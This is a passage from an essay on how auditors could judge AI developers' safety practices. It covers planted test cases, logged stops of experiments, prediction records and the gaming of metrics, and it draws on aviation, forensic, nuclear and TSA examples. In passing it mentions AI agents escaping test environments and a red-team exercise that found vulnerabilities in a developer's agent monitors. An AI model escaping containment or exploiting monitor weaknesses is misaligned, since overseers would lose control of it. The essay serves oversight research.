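Failures on a realistic test may also be hard to penalize. The aviation agency's ordinary inspectors had to put their fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where it was easy to see, because airlines could be fined only for failing standard tests they knew about. The Red Team hid its fake bombs among other objects, and the agency considered its findings unsuitable for penalties. AI regulators may face the same tradeoff, because a test predictable enough to justify a penalty may not be realistic enough to reveal failures. They could run both kinds of test and penalize a developer for ignoring what the realistic ones find, but not for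 the original failure.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence in criminal cases, is a working example outside aviation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory introduced disguised test cases in six sections, from toxicology to firearms. The laboratory first studied how real evidence reached each section so that the fake cases would look the same. It ran these tests in addition to the annual proficiency tests it needs for accreditation.

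AI developers have only begun to run such tests. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. This tested the monitors more than the people who answer the alerts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends exercises that would also test the people, such as simulating the theft of a model. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised exercises for several emergencies, including a pause in training, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the promise only partial credit because it concerned procedures that the company had not yet developed.

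Planted cases can also weaken the response to real ones. If staff receive one real severe alert a month and four staged ones, they may start to assume that every alert is a drill. A company can reduce this risk by planting fewer cases, requiring the same response to every alert, and revealing only afterwards which ones were staged.

### Stopping work

A record of staff stopping experiments is more convincing than a rule that lets them do it, because the rule is easy to write and stopping an experiment interrupts work that colleagues want to continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts will produce such a record if the company logs every pause.

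An auditor should look for stops that turned out to be unnecessary. An escape can be so much worse than a stop that most of the stops staff ought to make could be false alarms. If no stop has ever turned out to be unnecessary, staff are probably stopping work too rarely. The auditor should also ask what happened to the people who stopped the work, because one reprimand can discourage many others from doing so.

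A record in which nobody has ever stopped anything is as ambiguous as one without delays, because it may mean that nothing went wrong. Planted cases can settle this by showing what staff do when something appears to go wrong.

### A record of predictions

If a tool measures danger, its results should help predict later trouble. Checking this requires a record of the tool's results and what happened afterwards. Serious accidents are usually too rare for such a comparison, so researchers in other industries have used smaller, more frequent problems.

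Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear power sites, which included 97% of the country's plants. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared each site's average rating with eleven measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011.

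Sites with better ratings generally performed better. The correlation between ratings and unplanned reactor shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. (A correlation of −1 would mean that higher ratings always went with proportionally fewer shutdowns, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Of the 22 correlations between the overall rating and performance, 13 were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But only three measures were significantly correlated with the rating in both years, and the workplace accident rate was not significantly correlated with it in either year.

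One part of the survey, especially relevant to AI developers, asked whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect safety. Sites with low ratings on this had more complaints to the regulator, both that year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they have less confidence in their employer's process. An auditor could ask an AI developer's staff similar questions in confidence and count how many concerns bypass the company's channels.

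The study doesn't show that such surveys predict disasters. Where the overall rating correlated significantly with a measure, it explained 7% to 21% of the differences between sites, and none of the eleven measures counted major nuclear accidents.

Counts of small incidents can be misleading. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang compared major American airlines' rates of nonfatal incidents and accidents with their passengers' risk of death between January 1990 and March 1996. The correlations were all negative, ranging from −0.10 for incidents to −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents. They should have been positive if small problems were a warning of large ones. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled while the risk of death fell to a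 third of its earlier level.

There were few major airlines and very few fatal accidents, so the negative correlations may be due to chance. They may also reflect better reporting, because an airline that notices and reports more small problems can fix more of them. Either way, few reported incidents is not good evidence of safety. A developer that reports 40 incidents may have better monitoring than one that reports four.

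Serious accidents are so rare that chance can produce large differences between organizations. Between 1987 and 1996, passengers on USAir had about five times the risk of death of passengers on the other large, long-established American airlines. But Barnett and Wang calculated that if all these airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11% chance that one of them had as large a share of the losses. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been roughly a fifth of the others'. Similarly, if one AI developer had one serious escape and another had none, that would be weak evidence that the second had better tools.

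AI developers can learn more by predicting frequent events than rare, serious ones. For example, they can predict how often a monitor will block an agent from leaving its test environment. If they expect two blocks a month and get nine, they know within weeks that their test was a poor guide. They would still have to check whether these events are related to the serious ones.

### What outsiders can see today

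Public documents already provide some evidence for several of the signs:

- Safety frameworks contain some written actions, and old versions show how thresholds changed. Anthropic's changelog also gives reasons, to which outsiders can apply the three questions about whether a change is a correction or a retreat.
- Anthropic's report on its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's accounts of Astra give some dates for results and decisions.
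- OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives the time between an alert and the first attempt to stop the work.
- The Belfer Center study counts how many outside findings led to a public response.
- Successive system cards show which tests a developer has dropped.
- Incident reports by OpenAI and Anthropic show who discovered some of the failures.

Most of this evidence concerns famous incidents or decisions the company chose to explain. Published policies add little about everyday practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that about half of the developers' policies it reviewed indicated a dedicated incident-response framework, but warns that public policies do not reflect everything companies do internally.

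Outsiders may also be looking at the wrong tests. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build public safety benchmarks often did not know how anyone used them. Interviewees in industry said safety evaluations were necessary for consequential decisions, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks. A company that ignores its score on a public benchmark may therefore be acting on a better private test, or it may not be acting on any test.

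The share of incidents that outsiders find first is also hard to interpret, because a developer's own monitoring cannot detect everything. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors identified the pattern, and even data shared between all AI developers would not have revealed it. This share is a more useful sign for failures inside a company, such as an agent escaping from a test, which the company's own monitors should be able to detect.

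Only insiders can check several of these signs, such as how many serious alerts there were, including those that came to nothing, and who stopped an experiment. Outside evaluators could check them if they worked inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

Two early attempts were limited. One was the three-week review at Anthropic. In the other, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers would then publish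 which recommendations they planned to adopt and report their progress, so outsiders could see how many findings had led to changes.

### What happens when companies are judged by the signs

A sign becomes less reliable once a company gains from showing it. Suppose a developer has 40 serious alerts in a year and acts on 20 of them within 30 minutes, a rate of 50%. If it reclassifies 15 of the slow cases as minor, the rate rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%, although nobody has acted faster. A company can also appear to delay a release by announcing a date it never expected to meet.

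The share of results that led to a change is especially easy to inflate. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that TSA identified 62 risks between 2015 and 2019 that might require changes in screeners' training, and made changes in response to 56 of them (90%). But TSA had closed none of the nine weaknesses its testers had submitted for repair. The two figures concern different lists, and better training may have helped, but an agency could cite either figure as the share of problems it had dealt with. Auditors should therefore weigh changes by their cost and likely effect, and check whether the original danger remains.

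Written actions lose their value as a sign more slowly. A company can make them vague or set the triggers too high, but readers can see when they are vague, and comparing the triggers with staff's own estimates would show which are too high. Stops are also fairly hard to fake if auditors count only those that interrupted valuable work.

Planted cases are hardest to game when outsiders design them and keep the timing secret, because the surest way to do well is then to catch real problems. Predictions are also hard to fake if they concern events that the company does not control or record by itself, such as break-ins that victims report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be able to define their own measures and that they protect their criteria against gaming. A company that doesn't know which measure an auditor will check has less reason to focus on making any one of them look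 good.

TSA also found a way to discourage easy tests. It had been reporting the detection rates from its local teams' tests to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance, which gave it a reason to welcome high scores. From fiscal year 2018, it also judged airport security directors on how closely the local results matched those of the headquarters team, so a local team could no longer help its director just by running easy tests. GAO reported that the gap generally narrowed in the first half of that year but was still above TSA's limit at checkpoints. AI developers could likewise publish their own results on planted cases next to those of outside testers. A growing gap would be a warning that the internal tests had become too easy.
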